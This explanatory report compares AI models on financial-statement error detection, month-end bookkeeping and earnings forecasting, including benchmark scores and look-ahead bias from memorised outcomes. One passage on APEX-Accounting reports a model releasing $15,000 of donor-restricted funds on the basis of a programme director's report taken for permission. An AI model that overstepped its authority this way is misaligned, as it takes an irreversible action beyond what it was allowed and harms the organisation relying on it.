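This makes sense for the program, since an equality fails whether the difference is large or small. The models also had an unintended clue, because many planted errors left decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors instead of all of them, still with no false alarms. Qwen caught 83.9%.

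Most of the other models have no results on the rounded version, and Panda warns against treating the scores as a ranking. The benchmark is also easier in one respect than detecting fraud, because it changes a single figure at random, whereas someone falsifying accounts would change several so that they still agreed.

### How flagging everything can score well

In the full benchmark, 1,942 of the 1,985 cases contain an error, so a model that always answers "error" would be right 97.8% of the time. In the smaller model test, the same answer is right only 59.0% of the time, but it still does well on a common measure called F1. This combines precision, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of errors found:

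F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging everything gives a precision of 59.0%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 74.3%. The ordinary program has an F1 of only 68.1%, because it misses almost half the errors. GPT-5.5 therefore beats the program on F1, although its warnings gave the user no information.

False alarms do more harm when errors are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 sets of accounts contain an error. At GPT-4.1's rates, a model would flag all 10 and about 944 of the 990 correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms in 43 attempts, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.2%. At that rate, and with 79% of errors caught, it would flag about 8 faulty sets and 81 correct ones.

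One remedy is to score a checker by what its mistakes cost. *Priced, not passed* (2026) does this for AI agents that audit a year of invented company records. Under its scoring, flagging everything cost more than filing the records unchecked, and both agents tested did better than either strategy. These results are exploratory, and a rule-based program did better than both agents under conservative assumptions about enforcement.

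People tend to make the opposite mistake to GPT-5.5. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, compared models with human reviewers on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors are simple, such as an impossible date. The hardest group, which the researchers call reasoning errors, includes contradictions, such as the same growth rate given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table.

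| Reasoning errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 84.6% | 44.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 40.7% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 16.3% | 17.0% | 16.6% |

GPT-4o found more of these errors than the human reviewers, but over 70% of its warnings counted as wrong. Some of those were probably still useful, because a warning about the right sentence counted as wrong if it gave the wrong type of error. But GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the errors. Across all error types, its F1 was 48.3%, the highest of any model, compared with 63.6% for the human reviewers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

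### What an ordinary program catches

On the full benchmark, Panda's program found every cross-statement error but only 31.0% of the arithmetic errors and 14.2% of the year-over-year errors. It missed the rest because they broke none of its 15 equalities. It raised no false alarms because Panda had chosen equalities that hold exactly in the clean statements. When Panda extended the program to 30 equalities, including some that ignore missing lines, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. A bad rule can therefore cause false alarms whether a program or a model applies it.

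Allowing for rounding also lets more errors through. When the program ignored differences of up to 1%, the share of errors it caught fell from 52.8% to 38.6%, and with a 5% tolerance it fell to 21.5%. The misprinted receivables would pass a 1% tolerance on total assets, because 90 is only 0.2% of the total.

Checking that the statements agree cannot reveal an error that leaves them in agreement. If the invented company recorded a fictitious credit sale of 500 with no costs or tax, then revenue, profit, receivables and equity would each rise by 500. The cash flow statement would start from a higher profit and subtract a larger rise in receivables, so cash would still agree. To detect the error, an auditor would have to check whether the customer exists.

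An amount can also be correct but wrongly labelled. *FinVerify* (2026) cites a benchmark of AI agents' financial claims in which most of the failing claims paired the right value with the wrong company, item, period or unit.

### Errors from real filings

*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses mistakes that companies actually made. The benchmark draws on error messages from the Data Quality Committee, which publishes automatic checks of XBRL filings. Its 1,102 cases average about 34,000 tokens each. The three tasks are finding wrongly used labels, classifying faulty relationships between items, and checking figures. In the last task, the model has to report the figure in the filing and calculate what it should have been.

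GPT-4o classified 91.8% of the faulty relationships correctly, but no model got more than 13.86% of the 332 numerical cases right. For most models, calculation errors made up 70% to 83% of the numerical failures, and extraction errors made up most of the rest. "Calculation error" covers any wrong recalculated value, including a correct sum of the wrong lines. The share due to arithmetic alone must therefore be smaller, but the study doesn't report it separately.

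The test conditions also kept scores low. The models had to answer from the prompt in at most 512 tokens and without explanation, which ruled out a written chain of thought. GPT-4o was the only closed model among the 13. Fin-o1-14B, a small finance model, scored best even though 71% of its answers failed because they were in the wrong format.

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) report very different results in a newer study, *AUDITFLOW*. They collected 1,000 new numerical cases in the same way and wrote a program to apply the three committee rules behind them. The program alone got 86.7% right. A single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with access to the program got only 68.6%, partly because 19.1% of its answers were unusable. A team of three Claude agents with the program got 87.7%. It corrected 11 of the program's answers and changed one from right to wrong. The same arrangement with GPT-6.1 Sol, a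 recent OpenAI model, got 84.0%, below the program alone.

In a smaller test of 300 cases, removing the program's checks lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 83.3% to 23.3% and Claude's from 88.7% to 62.0%. Coding agents, which can normally write their own checks, depended much less on the supplied tools. On 100 cases chosen for their difficulty, GPT-6 Astra in Codex got 85 right with only the filing and descriptions of the rules, and 93 with the tools. The seven it still missed involved comparing a total with its breakdown, for example by region, and no other agent in the test solved them either.

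The program has an advantage here because the correct answers come from the same kind of rules it applies. Every case contains an error, so the study can't show how often these systems would raise a false alarm.

Tools that only look things up seem to help less. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 67 similar cases and tools for finding figures and following the links between them, but no ready-made checks. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software got 54.7% right. With GPT-5.4, accuracy ranged from 26.4% to 33.3% depending on the software. Most failures were again calculation errors in the broad sense.

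### From a warning to a correction

An auditor also has to locate the error, explain it and correct it. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this work in five stages, using a benchmark they also published as *AuditBench*. They introduced errors into S&P 500 companies' statements by removing a row, adding one, moving one to the wrong category or changing a number. The table shows GPT-4's results, with the second stage split into two rows.

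| Stage | One error | Several errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Judge whether the statement is correct | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Name the type of error | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| 2. Find the row | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| 3. Explain the error (similarity to a reference, out of 1) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4. Cite the right accounting standard first | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| 5. Correct the statement (text overlap, out of 1) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
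| Pass every stage | 4.1% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 also accepted every correct statement, unlike most of the newer models in FinVerBench. Its task was easier, because it could compare each row with a list of invented transactions that added up to it exactly, and it didn't have to allow for missing lines.

The 4.1% success rate understates how well the models did, because a case passed only if the corrected table matched the reference almost word for word and the right standard came first. The right standard came first in about a quarter of cases. The study tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without code or other tools.

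In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agents prepared audit workpapers for invented companies. Workpapers are the documents in which auditors record their tests and findings. The agents were much faster than auditors and did well on many parts of the work, but without corrective feedback they did not consistently produce workpapers good enough to support an audit conclusion.

### What a model adds to the program

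The results in *AUDITFLOW* suggest that a strong model's judgement is most useful where the program doesn't yet have a rule. One rule is that certain items must not be negative, and an early version of the program covered only some of them. Letting the models report errors that the program had missed raised accuracy from 69.7% to 84.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 62.7% to 73.7% with GPT-4o, but lowered it from 68.3% to 59.7% with a smaller Qwen model. Once the program covered more items, the gain shrank to two percentage points for Claude and disappeared for GPT-4o.

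A model can also look for contradictions in the documents behind the figures, but telling it that two totals disagree can make it worse at this. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, some of which contradicted one another. In one experiment, an accounting program showed each model where its balance sheet differed from its own journal entries and let the model revise it. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions between the documents.

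This is probably because the feedback encourages a model to remove differences, while a contradiction has to be reported. Given the misprinted receivables, a model that only makes the balance sheet add up could raise total assets to 36,618 and equity by 90. The balance sheet would then balance but still contain the misprint. To correct the misprint, the model has to detect that receivables of 6,980 conflict with the 790 rise on the cash flow statement.

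## Closing a company's books month by month

Most companies produce their financial statements in a monthly routine called the close, in which a bookkeeper turns the month's invoices and payments into a set of balances. The next month starts from those balances, so any mistake the bookkeeper misses carries over.

### What happens at month end

The bookkeeper assigns each payment and receipt to an account in the company's chart of accounts, its list of categories. For example, a $450 payment to the stationery chain Staples normally goes to office supplies.

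The bookkeeper then reconciles the cash balance in the company's ledger with the bank statement. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), a test from a company that sells accounting software, includes a simple case. The bank statement shows $8,200 and the ledger shows $9,700 because the bank hasn't yet credited a $1,500 deposit, so the ledger needs no correction.

Some costs don't match any payment that month, and the bookkeeper records them as adjustments. If a company paid $12,000 in advance for a year's insurance, the bookkeeper moves $1,000 from prepaid insurance, an asset, to expenses at each monthly close. In another of DualEntry's examples, customers owe $250,000 and the company expects not to collect 3% of it. It needs an allowance of $7,500 but already has $4,500, so it records an expense of $3,000. A model could calculate the $7,500 correctly and still make the wrong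 entry by recording all of it as the expense.

Finally, the balances carry forward. Revenue and expenses build up over the financial year, then reset to zero when the profit moves into equity. Cash, plant, debt and the other balance sheet accounts carry their balances into the new year.

### How long a wrong entry lasts

If the Staples payment is recorded as a marketing expense by mistake, two expense totals are wrong until the end of the year, but profit stays correct. A mistake that involves the balance sheet carries over into the next year.

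Suppose the invented company buys a machine for 120 (in thousands of dollars) in January of year 2. The machine is expected to last ten years, so the company should add 120 to plant and charge depreciation of 1 a month. A model instead records the whole 120 as an operating expense. It also records each monthly bank loan payment entirely as interest, although 24 of each payment repays the debt.

| End of month | Plant too low by | Debt too high by |
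|---|---:|---:|
| January | 119 | 24 |
| February | 118 | 48 |
| June | 114 | 144 |
| December | 108 | 288 |

The machine error is a single wrong entry, and it takes ten years to disappear from the balance sheet. The loan error grows because the model repeats it, as it is likely to do if it looks up how it treated last month's payment. By December the two errors have lowered the year's profit before tax by 396, equal to 9% of net income.

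Neither mistake affects cash, so the ledger agrees with the bank statement every month. The balance sheet also balances, because equity is too low by the same 396. The bookkeeper would find the loan error only by comparing the debt with the lender's figure.

### A year of one company's records

In July 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of how such errors build up. It used a year of financial data from a real company that sells software subscriptions, with millions of dollars in revenue. AI models had to close the company's books, and the researchers compared the resulting balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

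Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month's close. Later in the year, overall balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

Even a 1% error can matter, because 1% of the invented company's total assets is 365, about one month's profit. A 15% error would be about 5,500, more than the whole year's profit.

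If every month had added a new error of 1%, the total after a year would have been at most about 12%. The models therefore probably did worse in later months than in the first, and Penrose's description of their behaviour supports this. They put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before they had understood the source data. They then struggled to correct these entries, became confused by the errors in the accounts and stopped trying to fix them, which introduced more errors.

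AccountingBench covers only one company and compares the models' books with those of one accountant. Another accountant might have classified some items differently, which could explain part of a 1% difference but hardly one of 15%. The models tested date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the year-long close with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether current models still drift like this.

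A model's own notes are a poor substitute for a ledger. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) had agents read conversations and keep a running list of the transactions in them. The agents' most common error was leaving transactions out, but they also entered some twice and invented others. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a payment with the note "sandwich", although the word appeared nowhere in the conversation.

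The other study is FinBalance, the benchmark of contradictory documents described in the previous section. In the cases without contradictions, Tumpati and colleagues gave six models a company's opening balances and a bundle of documents for one month, quarter or year, and asked them to write the journal entries and the closing balance sheet. The best model got 46% of these balance sheets exactly right.

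The researchers also ran each model's entries through an accounting program and checked the resulting balance sheet. For DeepSeek Chat, the share of correct balance sheets rose from 6.7% to 47.3%. Three other models gained between 26 and 31 percentage points. These models had often recorded the right accounts and amounts but added them up wrongly, so accounting software should do that step. GPT-5's own totals mostly agreed with its entries, and it gained much less.

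The program can't correct an entry that cites the wrong documents. In a smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount had this error, so an auditor who followed their references would find invoices for something else.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

The best evidence on how recent models handle a single month's close comes from Mercor, the AI testing company. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that Mercor paid 12 junior accountants to work on four month-end tasks. The accountants were all licensed CPAs and averaged about five and a half years of experience. For each task, they had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

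| October 2026 | Score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | near 0% |
| Accountants without AI, average | about 37% |
| GPT-5 | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, and even the best accountant did worse than the model. Barton puts the cost of each correct item at $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, but some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still scored below that average.

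The tasks are simplified versions of ones that Mercor designed to make AI models fail, and they contain realistic requirements that are easy to miss. These requirements build on one another, so overlooking a single number could lower a score considerably. The 37% therefore doesn't mean that accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong. The task writers expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a more experienced one.

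The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked with these companies. In a real job, they would know how the company treated the same item last month. Barton adds that the tasks suited the models' strengths, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and did not require dealing with clients or knowing what to ask.

Four tasks are too few to show how often Claude would fail on others. Even on these four, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. The study also doesn't contradict Penrose's, because the accountants and models worked on separate month-end tasks, where their mistakes didn't carry forward over a year.

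Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. It licenses more than 50,000 expert-written tasks to AI developers, and Barton argues that useful benchmarks now take teams of experts tens of hours to build. To Mercor's credit, the article states the study's limits plainly. It also says the company considered not publishing the results because people might misread them.

### The full benchmark

The tasks in that study came from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, a company developing its own AI platform for accountants. The benchmark is much harder in its original form. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks at ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The model receives a short request and has to find the seven or eight files it needs without a list, then work with spreadsheets, code and accounting software. Another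 language model marks the answer against about 14 criteria, and its marks agreed with human experts' marks 97% of the time.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the highest share of any model, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%. Every model tried every task eight times, and none completed more than 21.5% of the tasks perfectly even once. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it completed only 2.6% of the tasks perfectly all eight times.

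These scores are low partly because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models did badly. The results therefore can't show how often a model would fail in an average month at an average company.

In one of the published examples, a misclassified item survived a reconciliation. A law firm pays some costs on behalf of its clients and should record them as an asset until it recovers the money. It had instead recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an expense. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of client advances with the matching ledger account. Both showed zero, so the model reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no change. They agreed only because the fees had gone to the wrong account. The model had found the bills but never opened the document on how to treat them.

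Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning was the main problem in 53 of them, and none failed because of a mistake in using tools. In seven cases, the model worked out the right intermediate result but then dropped or contradicted it. In another case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An agent framework modelled on Ramp's own accounting system raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

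Scores have risen since July, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 third with 70.4%. The rise isn't an exact measure of progress, because the benchmark now has 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that leading agents "cannot yet reliably close the books", since they complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

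### Why DualEntry's scores were lower

DualEntry's questions look much easier than Mercor's, yet the best models did worse on them for much of 2026. In *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, Chun (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro came first among 19 models with 66.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*.

These models are older than Claude Opus 5, but age is only part of the explanation. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Abaza, 2026) reports that DualEntry also tested Claude Opus 5, which scored 72.3%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% on the same test. The tests must therefore measure different things.

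| | Mercor's study | DualEntry, March 2026 | DualEntry, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four month-end tasks | 101 short questions | 101 short cases |
| Information | A company's working files | Chart of accounts, little else | A test company's books |
| Marking | Share of criteria met | All or nothing | Usually 0.8 out of 1 to pass, in two of three runs |
| Best score | 100% | 66.0% | 91.1% |

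A short question can be harder than a long one if it leaves out what the model needs. For DualEntry's question about the $450 payment to Staples, the expected answer is office supplies, but Staples also sells printers, which some companies would record as equipment. In Mercor's tasks, the model could search the company's files for guidance.

Digits, another accounting software vendor, found the same difficulty in real data. Public Accountant reports that no general model correctly classified more than 70% of Digits' 17,792 transactions. The right category for an Uber ride, for example, could depend on which of the company's accounts paid for it.

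Many of DualEntry's questions also require the model to create a record, such as a bill or a journal entry, with every account and amount in the right place. Ignacio Brasca, the engineer who built the test, told Accounting Today that a model could score 92% on classifying transactions and only 30% to 40% on writing journal entries. Models that were good at arithmetic usually did well on bank reconciliation, unless they left out a deposit that had not reached the bank. He said that the models were "doing accounting with the tools" that DualEntry had set up, so an unfamiliar tool could lower a model's score even if it could do the accounting.

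All-or-nothing marking lowers scores too, because an entry with one wrong line scores zero. It can't explain Claude Opus 5's lower score, though, since that model met every criterion in Mercor's study. Missing context and the need to produce records in DualEntry's format are more likely reasons, although we can't separate their effects using only the overall scores.

By October 2026, the best score had risen to 91.1%, shared by two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The best OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 84.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.2% but passed only 71.3% of the tasks in all three runs. Some of the progress since March may come from changes to the test. GPT-4 scored 19.8% in the first round, but Chun later gave its score as 39.8% in a guest article for CFO.com. GPT-4 had not improved in the meantime, so either the test had changed or one of the figures is wrong. DualEntry warns against combining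 results from incompatible versions.

Both vendors benefit from showing that general models fall short. DualEntry sells software that puts controls around AI, and Chun says this is why it wanted to know where AI fails. Digits tests its own product against general models. In the latest edition of its benchmark, the product classified 97.8% of 2,000 transactions correctly, 17 percentage points more than the best general model answering in one attempt. Even so, Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that leading general models now classify transactions better than the outsourced human accountants in the test, a result Digits has little reason to exaggerate.

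### Errors that reach the board

Accountants usually work with such software and review what it produces. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. Their review would be most useful for uncertain transactions, but MIT Sloan reports that accountants still tend to follow the software's suggestion when it proposes a different category for one.

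An August 2026 survey suggests that some AI errors get past every review. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives say that internal audits "have detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members". Workiva sells reporting software that it promotes as a way to trace and verify AI output, so it benefits from concern about these errors. It surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. If the 26% refers to those 847, it is about 220 people.

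At least one news report reversed Workiva's finding. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that audits had caught the errors before they reached outsiders or boards, but Workiva's release says that the errors did reach them.

In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45% were very confident and that the question was about annual reports.

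The 26% is the share of executives who answered yes, not an error rate. A single wrong figure in one board paper would be enough for a yes, and the error need not have been in the accounts, because the survey also covered risk and sustainability staff. But the question covered only errors that an internal audit found. An audit could easily miss a loan repayment recorded as interest, because the cash would still be right and the balance sheet would still balance.

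## Forecasting earnings from the statements

The invented company earned 4,268 in year 2, and its accounts contain clues about whether it will earn more or less in year 3. For example, receivables grew by 13%, faster than sales, which can mean that customers have started to pay more slowly. In 2024, Kim and colleagues reported that GPT-4 made better use of such clues than professional analysts. Other researchers suspect that results like this come partly from look-ahead bias, which occurs when the training data includes the outcomes being forecast.

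### The experiment

Kim and colleagues used annual accounts for 1968 to 2021 from Compustat, a commercial database, covering 150,678 firm-years (one company's accounts for one year) from 15,401 companies. For each firm-year, GPT-4 received two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements in a standard layout. It received no cash flow statement and no accompanying text. The researchers removed the company's name and replaced the dates with labels such as t and t − 1.

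With a simple prompt, GPT-4 only had to analyse the statements and predict whether earnings per share would rise or fall the next year. With a longer prompt, it had to follow an analyst's steps. It described notable changes, wrote out the formulas for key ratios, calculated the ratios and interpreted them. It then predicted the direction of earnings and explained its reasons in a paragraph.

| Method | Sample | Right direction |
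|---|---|---:|
| Same direction as last year | Analyst | 49.1% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | Analyst | 52.3% |
| Analysts, first month after the accounts | Analyst | 52.7% |
| Analysts, fourth to sixth month | Analyst | 56.6% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | Analyst | 60.4% |
| Logistic regression | Full | 52.9% |
| Trained neural network | Full | 60.5% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | Full | 60.3% |

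The analyst sample has 39,533 firm-years from 1983 onwards, each with forecasts from at least three analysts. The neural network used 59 financial variables. For each year's forecasts, the researchers trained it only on data from the previous five years, so the training data could not include the outcomes being forecast.

Nikolaev withdrew the latest version of the paper from the online archive arXiv in February 2025. These figures come from the November 2024 version, which is still available there. The withdrawal alone doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

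### How good is 60%?

Earnings rose in 55.5% of the firm-years, so always predicting a rise would have been right that often. The share was similar in the analyst sample, where this rule would have been more accurate than both the analysts' first forecasts and GPT-4 with the simple prompt. With the longer prompt, GPT-4 was more accurate than the rule by about five percentage points.

GPT-4 did more than follow the rule, since it predicted a rise only 53.0% of the time. The published totals imply that it was right about 65% of the time when it predicted a rise and about 55% when it predicted a fall, compared with 55.5% and 44.5% for random guesses. It was only slightly more accurate when it stated higher confidence. It got 62.4% right in the quarter of cases where it was most confident, about 2.6 points more than in the quarter where it was least confident.

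Kim and colleagues also note that GPT-4 had the highest F1 of the methods they compared, at 63.5%. This means little, because always predicting a rise gives an F1 of 71.4%. Always predicting a rise scores well because it catches every rise, just as flagging every set of accounts as wrong did well in FinVerBench because it caught every error.

The comparison with analysts is also less fair than it looks, because analysts forecast an amount and the researchers converted it into a direction. Suppose an analyst forecasts a profit of 4,260 for year 3 and the company earns 4,290. The forecast is off by only 0.7%, but it counts as wrong because the analyst predicted a slight fall and profit rose. A model that predicted a rise would count as right even if it forecast that profit would double. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 was better at predicting the direction of profit, whereas investors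 want analysts to forecast the amount.

Both GPT-4 and the analysts did worse on small companies, but the analysts handled losses and volatile earnings better, perhaps because they knew more about the business. Adding their forecasts to GPT-4's improved the prediction. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which GPT forecast earnings from press releases less accurately than analysts did.

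### Levy's objections

In *Caution Ahead* (2025, first posted in December 2024), Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago argues that much of the apparent superiority of AI models in accounting and finance has nothing to do with economic reasoning. His reasons are that language models reason very poorly with numbers and that commercial models have significant look-ahead bias, which may explain a large part of their success at prediction.

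*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) summarises experiments in which GPT-4o did badly on numerical tasks, and models' accuracy at prediction fell to chance when the figures in financial statements were altered. The suggested explanation is that the models had memorised the data.

How strongly the second experiment supports this depends on how the figures were altered. As in the earlier example of the misread cost of sales, changing one digit can turn a rise in profit into a fall. A good analyst would then make a different forecast, but it would still be marked against the same real outcome. Large random changes would therefore ruin a forecast whether the model worked it out from the figures or remembered the outcome.

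Multiplying every figure by the same number, such as 1.37, would be a better test. Revenue would become 73,868 and net income 5,847, but the net margin would still be 7.9% and every growth rate would stay the same. A forecast that depends on ratios and trends should not change. If accuracy fell, the model had probably relied on recognising the original figures.

### Can a model that calculates badly forecast well?

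Predicting a direction takes only rough figures. The invented company's net margin rose from 7.63% to 7.92%, so it would still appear to rise if a model calculated the second figure 3% too low. Gross margin changed proportionally less, falling from 35.6% to 34.7%, so calculating the second figure 3% too high would make the fall look like a rise.

Errors of this size were common. In FinAR-Bench, without formulas, a quarter of GPT-4o's ratios were more than 5% off. Suppose that with perfect arithmetic a model would predict the right direction with probability p, and that errors reverse its prediction in a random share e of cases. Then

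accuracy = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If p is 60%, accuracy falls to 58% when errors reverse one prediction in ten, and to 55% when they reverse one in four. The loss is small because the errors also correct some of the 40% of predictions that were originally wrong. Levy could therefore be right about arithmetic even if GPT-4's result did not come from memory. A score of 60% is also no evidence that GPT-4 calculated its ratios correctly.

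The ratios seem to have mattered. Kim and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction of earnings using only GPT-4's text.

| Text given to the network | Right direction |
|---|---:|
| All of it | 59.0% |
| Without the final reasons | 58.9% |
| Without the trend analysis | 57.1% |
| Without the ratio analysis | 55.7% |
| All of it, plus figures from the statements | 63.2% |

Leaving out the ratio analysis reduced accuracy the most, while GPT-4's closing explanation of its forecast added almost nothing. Combining the text with the figures gave the study's best result. A network that used only the figures was 60.1% accurate, so GPT-4's analysis contained something useful that this network had not extracted from the figures.

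On a fifth of the data, GPT-4 got 61.1% right and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 59.2%. They made opposite predictions in only 6% of cases, so both were wrong on about 37% of the firm-years, compared with 16% if their errors had been independent. Correct memories of the outcomes can't explain these shared mistakes. The two models more likely applied similar rules of thumb about what rising costs or falling margins mean for next year. GPT-3.5 got only 52.3% right with the same prompt, so not every language model could do this.

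Wrong inputs can spoil a forecast just as they spoil a ratio. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) lists failures in which models used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of Amadeus IT Group, or combined earnings per share for 2025 with a share price from 2024. Kim and colleagues avoided such errors by giving GPT-4 the right statements, but an analyst who gives a model only a company's name could still run into them.

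### How much models recall

Levy's second objection has gained a lot of support since 2024. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic figures from before October 2023, when its training data ended. It recalled the exact closing level of the S&P 500 on some dates, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They found no such recall for dates after the training data ended.

Telling the model to ignore what it had learned did not help. The researchers asked GPT-4o to forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters covered by its training data, but only 40% of quarters after that data ended. The 40% is imprecise because there were only a few such quarters, but a forecaster who did not already know the outcomes would not be right 98%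 of the time.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), tests whether a model uses recalled outcomes in its forecasts, since it can recall an outcome without using it. They first ask the model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, supplying only the name, ticker symbol and date. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers read the probability it gives to each.

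recall = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to the shares going up. Because the model predicted the rise without the headline, a researcher who showed it the headline and asked for a forecast would learn nothing about its judgement.

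The second step asks the model to classify real headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company. The researchers then fit a regression:

next-day return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (forecast × recall)

If b₃ is above zero, the forecasts are more closely related to returns when the model recalls more, which suggests that recall has leaked into the forecasts. For Llama, a forecast one step more positive went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher on average. This difference was about a third larger when recall was one standard deviation higher. The effect of recall was smaller, at 12%, for forecasts of capital spending based on transcripts of calls with investors.

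After Llama's training data ended, b₃ was no longer statistically significant. Gao and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but it is weaker than it seems because recall was by then close to zero for almost every company, leaving hardly any variation from which to estimate b₃. The later sample was also much smaller, with 7,568 headlines against 91,357, according to the slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026). The earlier effect could also have arisen because days that a model recalls well tend to be days of dramatic news, when good headlines go with larger price rises regardless of the model's recall.

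Memory alone is also unlikely to explain the forecasts' accuracy. A discussant of the paper noted in *Discussion* (2026) that Llama's forecasts could still predict outcomes after its training data ended. Somoza, Didisheim and Fraschini (2025), in *AI's Predictable Memory in Financial Analysis*, found that the bias from memory was negligible for smaller models and more detailed data. This bias must therefore be measured separately for each task and model.

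*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

### Does removing the name remove the memory?

Kim and colleagues removed names and dates because they expected this objection, and they tested whether GPT-4 could work out what was missing. For each of 10,000 firm-years, GPT-4 had to give the ten most likely companies and the most likely year. It identified the company 0.07% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, and almost always gave the same ten famous names, such as Tesla and Amazon. It got the year right 2.95% of the time and nearly always guessed 2019, 2020 or 2021. Accuracy was also very low in a smaller test with the step-by-step prompt.

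Removing names does not always stop a model from recognising a company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an investor call held by the furniture company Ethan Allen, after masking every name, number, place and date. The model still identified the company, the quarter and the year, 2018. With masked transcripts from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, it identified the company every time.

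The Ethan Allen transcript still mentioned production delays, a large order and a change in tax law, a combination that could describe few other companies. Standardised accounts contain no such clues, but Kim and colleagues left the exact figures in place, and a five-digit revenue figure is almost as distinctive as a name. A model could in principle have learned what followed a particular set of figures without being able to name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that failing to make a model recall something doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

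Other results count against this possibility. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models recall share prices better for recent years, so if GPT-4 had forecast from memory, its accuracy should have risen over time. Instead, it fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 5.4 points over the whole period. It also dropped sharply in 1974, 2008–09 and 2020, when a model that recognised the year could have predicted that many profits would fall. The trained network had no knowledge of the future, yet its accuracy changed in a similar way over time and was about the same overall. GPT-4 could therefore have reached its 60% accuracy from the statements alone.

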